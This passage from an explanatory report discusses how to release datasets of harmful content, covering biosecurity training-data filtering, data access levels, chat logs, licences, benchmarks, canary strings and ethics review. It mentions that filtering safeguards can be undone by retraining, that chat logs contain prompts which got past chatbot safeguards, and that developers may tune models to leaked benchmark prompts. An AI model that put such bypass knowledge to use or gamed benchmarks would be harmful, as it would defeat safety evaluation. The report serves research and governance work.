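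American law on dangerous pathogens leaves a gap that matters for datasets. The Federal Select Agent Program controls who may physically possess the listed organisms, but it doesn't control access to their genetic sequences, many of which are in public databases (Engineering Biology Research Consortium [EBRC], 2026).

### Removing weapons-related text before training

Developers can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by deleting the relevant documents from its training data. *Deep Ignorance*, whose authors include researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, gives the fullest public account of this method. A language model extracted key terms from the 24,453 biology papers that WMDP's makers had collected for unlearning. A program then searched the training data for documents containing at least two of these terms. The 91.58% of documents with fewer than two needed no further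 review.

The team designed a classifier to identify harmless documents among the 8.42% flagged by the list, but for the main phase of training they deleted everything flagged. They compared the two approaches in a shorter final phase, which used more scientific text. The list alone removed 9.36% of the documents in that phase, while the list and classifier together removed 4.96%, so the classifier labelled nearly half of the flagged documents harmless. Running it took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, so saving computing power was little reason to skip it. The team preferred to delete too much because a missed document could teach the model something dangerous.

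The filtered models had 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. They did no better than chance on a version of the WMDP biology test that prevents models from comparing the answer options, and their general abilities did not appear to suffer. They also withstood retraining on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the team had removed, more than ten times as much as models withstood when their safeguards were added after training.

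When the researchers supplied a dangerous passage containing the answer, filtered models used it about as well as unfiltered ones. A different safeguard, added after training, prevented this but stopped working when the team retrained the model on ordinary encyclopedia articles. None of the defences they tested withstood retraining combined with supplied text. A filter is therefore most useful against someone who has neither the documents it removed nor a search engine that can find them.

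These were small models by current standards, and the unfiltered one got only about half of the public WMDP biology questions right. A much larger model might work out some of the missing facts from the biology it is allowed to learn. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) also warns that a lower test score doesn't prove a dangerous ability is gone.

Later studies disagree about how long the effect lasts, perhaps because they tested different kinds of model. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used ordinary medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. They filtered it out of the training data and also trained the model to get worse at it. After both steps, a one-billion-parameter model needed more than 20 times as much retraining text to match an unfiltered model as it did after filtering alone. By contrast, *The Effectiveness and Durability of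 Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), which studied models trained on protein sequences instead of prose, found that developers' filtering could be undone with fairly few resources.

Companies reveal much less about their filters. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that the company reused GPT-4o's filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material on the training data, but not how much they removed. OpenAI also retrained the larger model to make it as dangerous as it could, and concluded that even this version, which it kept private, did not reach its "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk. The result is reassuring about the model but doesn't show how much the filters contributed, because OpenAI doesn't report a comparison with an unfiltered model. *Deep Ignorance* found the same lack of detail at other developers,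 none of which had explained precisely what they filtered, how much, or how they knew the filter worked.

### Does a published filter list point readers to what matters?

Developers have some reason for secrecy, since a list of terms to remove also shows which terms experts consider important. How much it reveals depends on the terms. "Pathogen" is common in biology textbooks, so readers learn nothing from seeing it on a list. But a rare technical phrase may lead straight to a few papers, and a reader who sees it on the list learns that those papers are worth finding.

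A classifier built to delete hazardous documents could be more revealing than a list, because anyone who has it can run it over a public collection of papers and read the highest-scoring ones first. The biology papers behind WMDP present a similar problem. They came from PubMed, a public database, but experts had already picked out the relevant ones, which is a good reason to require registration for the collection.

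Developers can still publish the number of terms, the share of documents removed and the share of a sample that turned out to be harmless, because these figures give an attacker almost no help. They can release the common terms and keep the rare ones for approved researchers. They can also run the whole procedure on a harmless subject, as Glarou and Jaggi did with medicine, and publish everything from that version.

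Secrecy about filters can also hide censorship. *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) argues that the same methods allow a developer to remove historical events or political views. Keyword filters are suited to erasing particular facts, and classifiers can remove more abstract ideas. If a developer reveals nothing about its weapons filter, outsiders have no easy way to tell whether it removes only weapons-related text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes a more practical problem: harmless documents often contain a few unwanted tokens, so deleting whole documents wastes good text. The alternative is to filter individual tokens.

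### Grading biological data by risk

Filtering protects a model only while the removed data is hard to get. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes controlling the most hazardous biological data at its source and sorting new data into five Biosecurity Data Levels.

| Level | Data covered | Who could use it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Nearly all biological data | Anyone |
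| 1 | General data on viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Users with managed access, whose activity is logged |
| 2 | Data on how certain animal viruses behave | Users with a verified identity |
| 3 | Data on how viruses that infect humans behave | Users with approval for a particular purpose, in a secure environment |
| 4 | Data on altered viruses that are more dangerous to humans than natural ones | Users screened in advance, in a secure environment |

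A trusted research environment is a secure setting where researchers bring their code to the data and can take away only results that have passed a check. Health researchers in England and the United States already work this way with patient records. Training a large AI model would require far more computing power, and Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay for a shared facility so that small laboratories can take part.

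A new, independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules, which would apply to private companies as well as publicly funded scientists. Researchers would classify their data before collecting it, local committees would review their decisions by a fixed deadline, and anyone who disagreed could appeal to an independent body. The rules would cover only new data. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) points out that nobody can recall hazardous data once it is on the open web.

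Axios also reports that more than 100 researchers have endorsed the framework, which seems to overstate their support. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* states only that they endorsed data controls, and the abstract of *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) describes a general plea to prevent misuse.

The proposal assumes that a model needs data closely related to the ability it acquires, though Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that this has not been fully tested. There is some evidence for it, since two biological models became worse at tasks involving viruses when their developers left out certain virus data. But other models can predict how well a virus will thrive from genetic sequences, without the laboratory measurements that the higher levels are meant to protect. If that becomes common, the levels will have to change.

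Graded controls could also slow the response to an outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) examines how the levels would have worked in the early days of the pandemic. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions on any pathogen causing a significant, continuing outbreak. However, scientists most need to share data in the first days, so the exception would have to apply before anyone knew whether the outbreak would become significant.

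The levels also cover sequences and laboratory measurements, not prose. Expert questions about troubleshooting experiments would apparently fall into level 0 and be open to anyone, although several makers of such tests consider them too sensitive to publish. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, extends graded access to software by matching checks on users to a tool's risk level. AI safety researchers still need an equivalent for text. They could open most of a collection, verify who uses the sensitive part, and let people test models on the most dangerous material without taking a copy.

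### Objections to withholding

Keeping a test private makes it harder for outsiders to find its flaws. Researchers were able to discover that choosing the longest answer improves scores on WMDP because they could read the questions. The same flaw in a private test might go unnoticed for years. Li and colleagues also complain that private tests hold back research and cover only a few routes to harm. These are good reasons not to keep everything private, but some material can still be withheld. Li and colleagues published most of their questions and compared the results with those from the withheld ones. An independent expert could also inspect a private test under an agreement and report its faults without quoting it.

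Critics also argue that hiding public information achieves little. This is true of textbook facts, but less convincing for a collection that experts have selected and sorted. *ABC-Bench* offers some evidence that publication matters. The agents did very well on two tasks with well-documented methods and worse on another for which nobody had published a method. That task may just have been harder, but including a worked solution in the benchmark would have removed whatever protection the lack of a published method provides.

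Restrictions can also shut out people with good reasons for access. A well-known laboratory can arrange a private test by email, while a student or a researcher in a poorer country may get no reply. These people can develop methods using harmless substitutes and public proxies, but can't confirm that the methods work on the real material. Graded access is fairer only if applications have published criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal, which is why Bloomfield and colleagues stress all three.

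Even careful partial publication may offer less protection than it seems to. The study of protein models identifies its central conclusion, that filtering takes few resources to reverse, as a possible information hazard. Its researchers published the conclusion because it gives developers a reason to build other safeguards, and withheld the models, the filtered data and the retraining code. But they state that the paper contains everything needed to reproduce the results, including the training settings, and that all the sequences came from public sources. Withholding the other materials is therefore more likely to slow down a skilled imitator than to stop one.

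## Who should be able to obtain the finished dataset?

Few people who might want a harmful-content dataset would rebuild it themselves, so the terms of release affect who obtains it. A team has options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. The table lists the forms of release from most to least open.

| Form of release | What it stops | What it costs users | What it leaves exposed |
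| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Free download | Nothing | Nothing | Everything, to anyone |
| Click-through terms | Web crawlers and casual visitors | An account and contact details | Everything, to anyone willing to click |
| Approved applicants | People who can't give a plausible reason | A wait, and perhaps a refusal | Everything, to those approved and anyone they share it with |
| Signed agreement | Careless sharing by institutions with a reputation to lose | Paperwork; people without an institution may be unable to sign | The same, but with someone to hold responsible |
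| Post numbers without text | Republication of deleted posts | Access to the platform; missing posts | Posts still online, and the accounts behind them |
| Secure server where outsiders run code | Copying | Slow work with limited software and computing power | Whatever slips out with the results |
| Hidden test run by its owner | Reading the items or training on them | No way to check the items | The prompts, to whoever operates the model being tested |
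| Statistics only | All access to the text | No way to check or reuse anything | Small counts |

### Chat logs

People who used WildChat's free chatbot agreed to publication twice, according to *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026). The second pop-up read, "By clicking OK, I agree that my data may be published or shared." Consent is weaker for the million conversations with 25 chatbots that Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) describe in *LMSYS-Chat-1M*. Those users consented by accepting the website's terms of use.

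Zheng and colleagues tried to remove conversations containing personal information but deliberately kept the unsafe ones. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 54,427 conversations, or 5.4%, and missed many other unsafe ones. The team trained a small model as a moderator using flagged messages from the log. Its score on a set of difficult messages rose from 0.35 to 0.65, where 1 is perfect and GPT-4 scored 0.71. They couldn't have done this with a log stripped of unsafe conversations. Three years later, *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* reused 777,453 of the conversations. Because Zheng and colleagues had run the same detector over the whole log, the later study could compare flagged content across models without differences between detectors affecting the results. The log also contains prompts that got past the safeguards of leading chatbots, though those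 chatbots date from 2023.

Anyone can download the version of WildChat without toxic conversations. The full version appears to be harder to get, since Deshmukh and colleagues, who used it, thank one of WildChat's creators for help with access. Zheng and colleagues call their log publicly available, although its host, Hugging Face, has required users to accept a licence first.

A newer log, *sharetrawl*, requires people to request access. In September 2026 it held 244,484 conversations from nine platforms, some containing toxic output, that users had made public through share links. Anyone who obtains the dataset must not redistribute it, and must delete any conversation that the maintainers say is no longer available. The deletion rule is a good one, because the people in this log agreed to even less than WildChat's users did. Someone who posts a link to an amusing chat hasn't agreed to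 have it included in a research dataset. About 31% of the links came from the list behind ShareChat, so a list published for one study became the starting point for a collection with different terms.

Conversations can also reveal connections that the log's makers tried to hide. WildChat replaces IP addresses with hashes, but Deshmukh and colleagues found nearly identical prompts under different hashes and treated them as one person's work. They did this only to avoid counting one user several times. Anyone else with the file can match prompts the same way and then try to identify the person.

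### What can a licence enforce?

SORRY-Bench is a set of about 9,200 unsafe requests for testing whether models refuse. *Dataset Card for SORRY-Bench Dataset (2025/03)* (2025) contains a click-through agreement that allows academic and commercial research on several conditions:

- Users may not train a model on the requests for a harmful purpose, or give them to a model that can produce images, audio or video.
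- They may not try to identify anyone in the data.
- They may not pass the dataset to anyone else.
- They must delete every copy if the maintainers ask, and confirm in writing that they have done so.
- The maintainers can end the agreement at any time without giving a reason.

*Research Use of Data Agreement v1.0*, a ready-made contract, lets users pass data on for research as long as they follow its terms. This makes replication easier, because a team can publish its data and code together. SORRY-Bench's terms instead require everyone to get the data from the original source, which is less convenient but means that they get the current version.

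The SORRY-Bench page listed 1,129 downloads in the previous month and one contact person. Some of the downloads were probably repeats, but one researcher still can't check what hundreds of users do with a file. Nobody appears to have measured how often people break the terms of harmful-content datasets, or whether having to click "accept" deters anyone who means harm. Honest users do learn the rules when they accept them, and the login keeps ordinary web crawlers away from the file. If the form collects email addresses, the team can also tell users about later removals.

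Approving each applicant gives the team more control, but it only works if someone answers the applications. There seems to be no published response rate for harmful-content datasets. In medicine, Gabelica and colleagues (2022) asked for the data behind nearly 1,800 papers whose authors had promised it on request, and received it for fewer than 7%. A team that can't commit to answering applications for several years should choose a form of release that doesn't require individual approval.

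### AILuminate's public and hidden prompts

MLCommons offers AILuminate, its benchmark of hazardous prompts, in four versions. The table gives the terms in MLCommons' *Technical Users*.

| Test | Prompts | Terms for the prompts | What grades the answers | Can users publish results? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Demo | 1,200 | Free use with credit (CC BY 4.0) | An open-source model | No |
| Offline practice | 12,000 | MLCommons' own licence | An open-source model | No |
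| Online practice | 12,000 | MLCommons' own licence | MLCommons' private grader | No |
| Official | 12,000 | Confidential | MLCommons' private grader | Yes |

MLCommons calls the practice prompts public, but people who want the full set have to contact MLCommons. Its documents are also inconsistent about the source of the demo prompts. Ghosh and colleagues say they come from the practice set, but the *Technical Users* page describes them as a sample of the official test. If the web page were right, anyone could train a model on a tenth of the secret test, so the paper's version seems more likely.

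Even the official test isn't completely hidden. When MLCommons runs it, the developer or hosting company operating the system under test could record the prompts. MLCommons therefore keeps reserve prompts that it can rotate into the test. If a model does much better on the old prompts than on the new ones, its developer may have tuned it to the old ones.

MLCommons also uses contracts and penalties. Suppliers may not sell the same prompts to anyone else. Developers may not tune a model to refuse the benchmark's topics, and the version they advertise must be the one MLCommons tested. Breaking the rules can lead to a permanent ban. Ghosh and colleagues say MLCommons may check compliance by technical means and through developers' declarations, but they give no figures on how often either method detects a violation.

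MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* forbid anyone to publish unofficial results, even from the demo prompts. This prevents companies from advertising flattering scores on the demo prompts, but it also prevents a researcher who finds that those prompts favour evasive answers from publishing the scores that would prove it. The demo prompts' licence, however, allows any use with credit. A court might rule that the licence prevails, but a student is unlikely to risk a legal dispute.

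### How many posts disappear?

When a team releases only tweet IDs and labels, some of the tweets disappear before other researchers look them up. *This Sample seems to be good enough!* (2022) collected more than 100,000 tweets over 24 hours and checked for them on each of the next ten days. After one day 6.1% were missing, and after ten days about 10.8%. Tonneau and colleagues found 20.4% of hateful tweets missing after five months. *It's Not Just Hate* (2022) estimated a loss of about 25% from its own collection of harmful speech, and notes that hate speech datasets lose a particularly large share because platforms suspend the accounts and remove the posts. These studies cover different periods, so their figures don't show how much faster abusive posts disappear than others.

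Missing posts matter less if the remaining posts resemble them. In *A Longitudinal Assessment of the Persistence of Twitter Datasets*, Zubiaga (2017) tried to re-collect 30 datasets containing more than 147 million tweets in total. Older datasets had lost more tweets, but the remaining text was still largely representative of the original. Information about users, such as their follower counts, was less representative.

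Platforms delete abusive posts because they are abusive, so that result is less reassuring here than it would be for a study of, say, football. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 abusive tweets and 9,000 others, and loses 25% of the abusive ones and 10% of the rest. The abusive share falls from 10% to 8.5% (750 of 8,850 tweets). The remaining abuse is probably also milder or harder to recognise, since moderators are likely to have removed the most obvious cases. Two teams that download the dataset a year apart may therefore get different scores from the same classifier.

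Users also depend on the platform for access. Twitter, now X, ended free access for academics in 2023, so a laboratory without funding may be unable to fetch even the posts that are still online.

Releasing post IDs protects people who delete their posts but exposes those who don't. Anyone can use a tweet's ID to find the tweet and the account that posted it, so publishing a file that marks certain IDs as "hateful" amounts to accusing identifiable people, sometimes wrongly. A masked quotation would reveal less. A team that releases IDs should consider restricting access to the labels.

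Chat logs can be shared in a similar way. Deshmukh and colleagues plan to release labels and the numbers that link them to conversations. Anyone who wants the conversations themselves will have to get them from WildChat, whose creators remove material when users ask. Those removals only take effect for people who use the current version. UMass Unity's *Wildchat*, a page from a university computing cluster, lists a copy downloaded in July 2024 from a third party's repository. Nothing suggests that this breaks a licence, but the copy will still contain anything removed since then unless somebody updates it.

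### Canary strings

A canary string is a unique marker, usually containing a long random code, that a team puts in its files so that developers can keep them out of training data. The Eastvale messages could carry this one:

`DO-NOT-TRAIN eastvale-canary-9f27c1d8-40be-7a63`

A developer who searches training text for known canaries can delete every document that contains one. The team can also give a finished model the first half of a canary's code and check whether it produces the rest. A model is very unlikely to produce a long random code by chance, so one that completes it was almost certainly trained on text containing it, though that text may have been an article about the dataset.

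Developers don't have to look for canaries, and nobody appears to have measured how many do. At least one canary is known to have failed, at a large company that checks for contamination. OpenAI disclosed in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 that parts of BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, had accidentally got into the training data, even though BIG-bench's files carry a canary string. OpenAI left BIG-bench out of its reported results, so the mistake didn't distort them.

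Canaries also get lost when people copy text. A person who pastes a test question into a chatbot is unlikely to paste the canary too. Zheng and colleagues warn that their log may contain questions from two well-known benchmarks, so a developer who trains on the log could contaminate a model without using the benchmarks' own files. Putting the canary in every record helps a little more than putting it once at the top of a file. A login is probably better protection, and a team can use both. The canary also helps a team find stray copies, because searching for it should turn up little else, but people who want to misuse the dataset can run the same search.

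### Versions, complaints and withdrawal

Every release needs documentation of where the texts came from, who labelled them, what the team removed, and what users may do with the dataset. It also needs a version number. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) describes how researchers used Iris, a famous dataset of flower measurements, for years before anyone noticed that several versions with different values were in circulation. Small changes can also affect safety results. The March 2025 version of SORRY-Bench dropped a category about impersonation, partly because most models more or less complied with its requests, so most models would look slightly safer on the new version without having changed.

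Somebody has to receive complaints from people who find their messages in the data. A student's university email address may stop working after graduation, so a shared address is better. *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) recommends arranging in advance who will look after a dataset once its makers have moved on.

There is no standard procedure for withdrawing a dataset, and creators often take one down without explaining why or telling people to stop using it. The *Field Guide* passes on a framework for withdrawing datasets properly. The notice should give the reasons, a timeline, the steps for removal and for limiting any damage, a way to appeal, and rules for anyone who still needs access, such as historians or lawyers. Creators should also use it to ask researchers to confirm in future papers that they haven't used the withdrawn version. The notice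 belongs where the download used to be, since people will look there.

Even a clear withdrawal notice can't recover copies that people have already downloaded. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* reports that withdrawn datasets often stay in use, including in peer-reviewed papers. *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* summarises an article reporting that altered versions of DukeMTMC and MS-Celeb-1M, two collections of images of people, were still online after their makers had retracted them. In some versions, people had added masks to the faces to improve facial recognition during the pandemic. NudeNet's illegal images may also survive on the computers of researchers who downloaded the dataset early.

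The law may not help maintainers get copies deleted either. ConductAtlas' *Public Repository Perpetual Irrevocable User License*, an analysis of Hugging Face's terms, states that making a repository public gives every other user a permanent licence to copy and share it. SORRY-Bench's agreement gives its maintainers the right to demand deletion, but it isn't clear which terms would prevail if someone refused. Even if the agreement did, maintainers could only contact people whose addresses they had, and deleting the file would not undo its effect on a model already trained on it.

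### One set of messages, released three ways

Suppose a team has collected 10,000 messages from the Eastvale forum and labelled 1,000 of them as abusive. It has removed the user names but kept the wording. Some islanders on the forum jokingly call one another "skelvin". None of the annotators came from the island, and they labelled 60 of these jokes as hate. The table shows what would probably happen under three forms of release.

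| Event | Free download | Signed agreement | Hidden test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An islander studying abroad doubts the labels | Finds the 60 errors in an afternoon | Finds them after weeks of paperwork, if a university will sign | Never sees them |
| Another team wants to repeat the study | Can do so at once | Can do so after approval | Can only ask for a new score |
| A writer asks the team to remove a message | The team deletes its copy; others remain | The team asks every signatory to delete it | The team deletes it |
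| A harasser wants to find islanders to abuse | Searches the file | Probably doesn't get the file | Gets nothing |
| A developer trains on the messages by accident | Quite likely | Unlikely | Unlikely, unless the developer records the prompts |

The argument for openness looks strong in the first row. With a hidden test, a classifier that correctly left the jokes alone would be scored as missing 60 of the 1,000 messages labeled abusive, and its developer would see only a disappointing score. Developers might then train their filters to delete the jokes, so secrecy meant to protect islanders would silence them. An outside reviewer could catch the mislabeling, but only if the team happened to choose one who knew how islanders talk.

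Open data also helps people who would never have asked for it. For example, Ghosh and colleagues compared the length of prompts in AILuminate, a largely closed benchmark, with the length of real prompts in LMSYS-Chat-1M, an open log.

The argument for restriction is strongest in the third and fourth rows. A harasser who knows the forum can already find the messages there and gains little, but the dataset saves everyone else the search and preserves messages after their writers have deleted them. Restricting the dataset also lets the team open it later, whereas an open release can't be undone.

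People often worry that someone will train an abusive model on released abusive text. *ToxicChat* (2023), a public dataset of real messages to a chatbot, acknowledges this risk but argues that the need for better filters outweighs it. That seems right for ordinary abuse, since anyone who wants to build such a model can find plenty of toxic text elsewhere. But the argument doesn't address what to do when someone who wrote one of the messages wants it removed.

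Open release is also fairer to small, poorly funded laboratories because it saves them money, but the people whose data is released bear the risk, and they may be poor too. *AI Fiction in the Wild* points out that WildChat's users may have had low incomes or lived in countries that ban ChatGPT, which could be why they accepted a free chatbot in exchange for their data.

The best choice for the Eastvale messages is probably a mixture of open, restricted and withheld data. The team could publish its labelling instructions, its code, the overall figures and a few hundred invented messages, including jokes between islanders, so that anyone could question its labels. It could release most of the real messages under a signed agreement and keep the rest as a hidden test set. A community group on the island should be able to vouch for applicants who have no university affiliation, and the team should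 publish how many people applied, how many it accepted and how long applicants waited.

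## What do ethics boards, conferences and professional codes require?

The Eastvale team's university may have an ethics board, a committee that reviews research involving people. Americans call it an institutional review board (IRB), and Canadians call it a research ethics board (REB). Any conference that publishes the team's paper will also have its own rules. An ethics board can stop a harmful project before it starts, but it often has no authority over a dataset of existing text. A conference can question any paper, but by then the team has already collected and labelled the data.

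### When does an American board have authority?

American ethics boards apply the Common Rule, a regulation for research that federal agencies carry out or pay for. Many universities also follow it for their other research, but a company that funds its own work usually doesn't have to. The board first decides whether a project is research and whether it involves a human subject. If either answer is no, the rule doesn't require the board to review the project.

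The core definition of a human subject has hardly changed since 1981. The wording reprinted in the National Academies' *Tracing Changes in Regulatory Language* defines a human subject as a living individual about whom a researcher obtains either data "through intervention or interaction with the individual" or "identifiable private information". The current version, from 2018, adds biological samples and makes clear that a person can be a human subject even if the researcher only analyses information somebody else collected.

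Information is private if people can reasonably expect that nobody will record it or make it public, as with a medical record. It is identifiable if the researcher can readily find out whose it is. Posts on an open forum usually aren't private, so a board may well decide that the Eastvale messages involve no human subjects, even with the user names attached. Research on private information can still be exempt if the information is publicly available, or if the researchers record it without identifying details, don't contact the people and don't try to re-identify them.

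The word "readily" matters more than it used to. Lermen and colleagues showed that a board can no longer assume text is unidentifiable just because it contains no names, at least for long posting histories. The 2018 version does require federal agencies to re-examine what counts as identifiable at least every four years.

Even when a board has authority over a study, under the rule it "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". The rule's example is an effect on public policy, and the clause is useful when a study might reach politically unwelcome conclusions. But it also gives a board little basis for asking whether an outsider could use a set of weapons-related questions to hurt people. Boards never review many such datasets, because a collection of journal articles, for example, involves no human subjects.

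Harm to annotators often goes unreviewed for a different reason. The American definition of a human subject is someone *about whom* the researcher obtains information. Park and colleagues measured the moods of people who moderated hateful comments, so those people would count as human subjects. If a team hired the same people to label the same comments for a classifier, the labels would be information about the comments, and a board would probably regard the annotators as workers, even though they would read the same abuse.

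A small change in the study can bring annotators under ethics review. For example, a team that records their age, gender and politics to find out why they disagree is collecting information about them. A team that plans to do this should ask its board before hiring anyone.

SACHRP, the committee that advises the US health department on human research, recommends in *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* that boards identify and try to minimise risks to living people whom a study exposes to harm, even if they don't meet the definition of a human subject. SACHRP acknowledges the worry that boards already overreach, but argues that they have the right expertise for this. Its advice is not binding, and it applies only to projects that a board is already reviewing, so it would not help the annotators of a dataset that has no human subjects.

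### A comparison with Canada

The gap also exists outside the United States. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, notes that ethics committees have traditionally covered only research on human subjects, and that many guidelines exempt public and reused datasets.

Canada's national policy, the *Tri-Council Policy Statement*, applies at institutions that receive federal research grants. It defines participants as people whose data or responses are relevant to answering the research question. Like the Common Rule, it exempts much public information, but only where people have no reasonable expectation of privacy. It calls for review before researchers use identifiable posts from online groups with restricted membership, such as chat rooms and self-help groups. An open Eastvale forum would probably be exempt in both countries. If only members could read it, a Canadian board would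 have a stronger case for reviewing the project.

Under the Canadian policy, a board may also raise concerns about student researchers' safety with the students and their supervisors, although this is not part of the board's formal duties. This goes further than the Common Rule but does little for hired annotators who aren't students.

### Codes for research without human subjects

Computer-security researchers ran into the limits of boards earlier than most. Around 2009 they were arguing about whether it was acceptable to infiltrate botnets, which are networks of computers that criminals have hijacked. The owners of those computers were not participants in any study, but a careless experiment could hurt them. This debate led to the *Menlo Report*, which the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012. It has four principles:

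- Respect for persons: seek informed consent where possible, and protect people who can't give it.
- Beneficence: identify the likely harms and benefits, and reduce the harms.
- Justice: share the burdens and benefits of research fairly.
- Respect for law and public interest: obey the law, be open about methods and take responsibility for the results.

The first three principles of the *Menlo Report* come from the Belmont Report of 1979, on which the Common Rule is also based. The main difference is that the *Menlo Report* tells researchers to consider everyone the work might affect, which here includes annotators, people named in a message and strangers whom misuse could harm.

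No board enforces the *Menlo Report*, and its influence spread slowly. In *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2026) studied 99 calls for papers from the four leading security conferences and interviewed 20 researchers. No call mentioned the *Menlo Report* until 2022, ten years after it appeared. Interviewees found it not very "actionable" and too focused on the problems of its time. The Department of Homeland Security has since archived it, but security conferences still refer authors to it.

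The Association of Internet Researchers, a scholarly society, has less formal guidelines. The third edition, from 2019, has few fixed rules. Instead, researchers work through a series of questions at each stage, from planning to publication, and should give more protection to more vulnerable people. Even if anyone can read a post, its writer may not have expected to be studied. The guidelines also cover researchers' safety. They suit a project like Eastvale well because its risks change between collecting the messages and quoting them. However, two careful teams could follow the guidelines and reach opposite decisions.

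In *Ethical issues in research using datasets of illicit origin* (2017), Thomas, Pastrana and colleagues examined more than 20 peer-reviewed papers that used stolen data, such as leaked passwords. The papers handled the ethics inconsistently, and some ignored it. Few recorded approval from an ethics board, and the reasons given for exemptions suggested faults in the boards' procedures. Many papers had failed to identify their benefits as well as their harms, so some researchers may have had a better case for using the data than they made. The analysis doesn't conclude that researchers should never use stolen data.

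Research teams often defend their use of a dataset by saying the data is already public. That defence is stronger if the team releases no records and can explain why lawful data wouldn't answer their research question.

### What the main conferences ask

AI researchers publish much of their work at conferences, so conference rules can cover projects that no ethics board will review, including company projects. Three sets of rules are the most relevant. ACL Rolling Review's *Responsible NLP Research checklist* applies to papers submitted through the reviewing service that the main language-processing conferences share. NeurIPS (2026), a leading machine-learning conference, has a code of ethics. USENIX, which runs a major security conference, published detailed ethics guidelines for the 2026 conference and still recommends them to authors for 2027.

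| Subject | ACL Rolling Review | NeurIPS | USENIX Security |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Offensive content | Say how you checked for it | Say whether the work could promote hate speech or abuse | Count exposure to disturbing content as a harm |
| Identifying information | Say how you checked for it and protected people | Minimise it, unless the people have given informed consent | Count a breach of privacy as a harm, even without other damage |
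| Annotators | Report instructions, warnings, recruitment and pay | Pay at least the local minimum wage | Say how you protected the research team |
| Misuse | Discuss potential risks | Consider foreseeable misuse | Consider effects after publication |
| If a paper falls short | A reasoned "no" is acceptable; systematic gaps lead to rejection without review | Ethics reviewers suggest changes; rejection is rare | The committee may reject it on ethical grounds |

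The ACL checklist has the most specific questions. One asks whether authors discussed how they checked for data "that names or uniquely identifies individual people or offensive content", and how they protected the people concerned. Another asks for the full instructions to annotators, including "disclaimers of any risks". Others cover consent, and whether a board approved the data collection or found it exempt. The question that covers misuse is "Did you discuss any potential risks of your work?" Under the guidance, authors still need to discuss effects on society even if they have a board's approval.

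The checklist's advice on anonymisation needs updating because it recommends one-way hashes without mentioning that they need a secret key. Unlike HarmCheck, the checklist also has no question about how a paper displays harmful examples.

Authors can answer "no" to any question if they explain why, and the checklist states that this "is not grounds for rejection". This leniency is sensible because an author who expected a penalty for admitting that nobody warned the annotators would have a reason to hide it. Because authors come from many countries, ACL Rolling Review's *Guidelines for Ethics Reviewing* tell ethics reviewers to judge papers by the ACL code of ethics instead of national law, so teams still have to check for themselves that their work is legal.

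The NeurIPS code covers some things that an ethics board might not. Authors whose institutions have no formal review can use an informal equivalent, such as a review by colleagues. Anyone who builds a dataset from real people's data should ask those people for consent or explain why this wasn't possible, and a team that studies abusive posts will nearly always have to explain. The code also rules out research whose main aim is to make weapons more lethal. Penalties for breaking the code can include revoking a paper's publication.

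According to the NeurIPS call for ethics reviewers, a paper gets an ethics review mainly when an ordinary reviewer flags a concern, so a problem that no ordinary reviewer notices will probably get no further attention. Ethics reviewers recommend changes, and the program committee decides whether to accept the paper. The committee may reject a paper that grossly violates the code, but this is rare, and in past cases the authors received guidance and an invitation to revise and resubmit.

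The USENIX guidelines cover the research team's welfare in the most detail. They give hate speech research as an example of work that can harm researchers, and say authors should report both the steps they took and the risks that remained. Junior members must have had the power to make decisions that were right for them. The guidelines state that IRB approval is not enough, because boards aren't expected to know computer security well. They add that sometimes "the most ethical path is not to do the research".

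### When a dataset has to be public

A team that wants to limit access to its data may have trouble at the NeurIPS track for evaluations and datasets, whose call for papers requires authors to make accepted datasets public by the deadline for final versions. According to the track's FAQ, authors may restrict access if this is necessary for the public good, but only through an established procedure that is open to a large section of the public, gives access quickly and will remain in place for many years. NeurIPS calls this "an exceptional measure" and warns authors not to use it to shield data behind a transfer agreement. Misuse of the exception can lead to rejection without review.

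These conditions would protect applicants from the slow and arbitrary refusals that make restricted datasets frustrating. They fit medical records, which already have suitable access schemes. A small team sharing a dataset of abusive messages would find them much harder to meet, and the signed agreement suggested for Eastvale might well not meet them. The track does allow a private test set if the public part of the dataset is the paper's main contribution.

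Authors also have to describe a new dataset in a standard, machine-readable file. In *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*, Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026) announced that this file must now include information about responsible use. The NeurIPS hosting guidelines require authors to cover topics including personal or sensitive information, known biases, how annotators labelled the data, and the risks of misuse. Submissions that leave these fields out may be rejected. Because the file stays with the dataset, later users can read the warnings without finding the paper.

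### Do authors comply?

Shmueli and colleagues' *Beyond Fair Pay* (2021) examined about 700 papers that used crowd workers, published at leading language-processing conferences between 2015 and 2020. About 17% mentioned pay, and only about 2% mentioned review by an ethics board. Some of the other projects may not have needed review, but readers could not tell which. Also in 2021, Rogers, Baldwin and Leins proposed a checklist for responsible data use, which the ACL used as one of the models for its own checklist.

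The largest recent audit, *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), covers 2,667 annotation tasks in 1,603 papers from 2018 to 2025. The table shows how often papers reported some of the basic details.

| Detail | Share of tasks |
| --- | --- |
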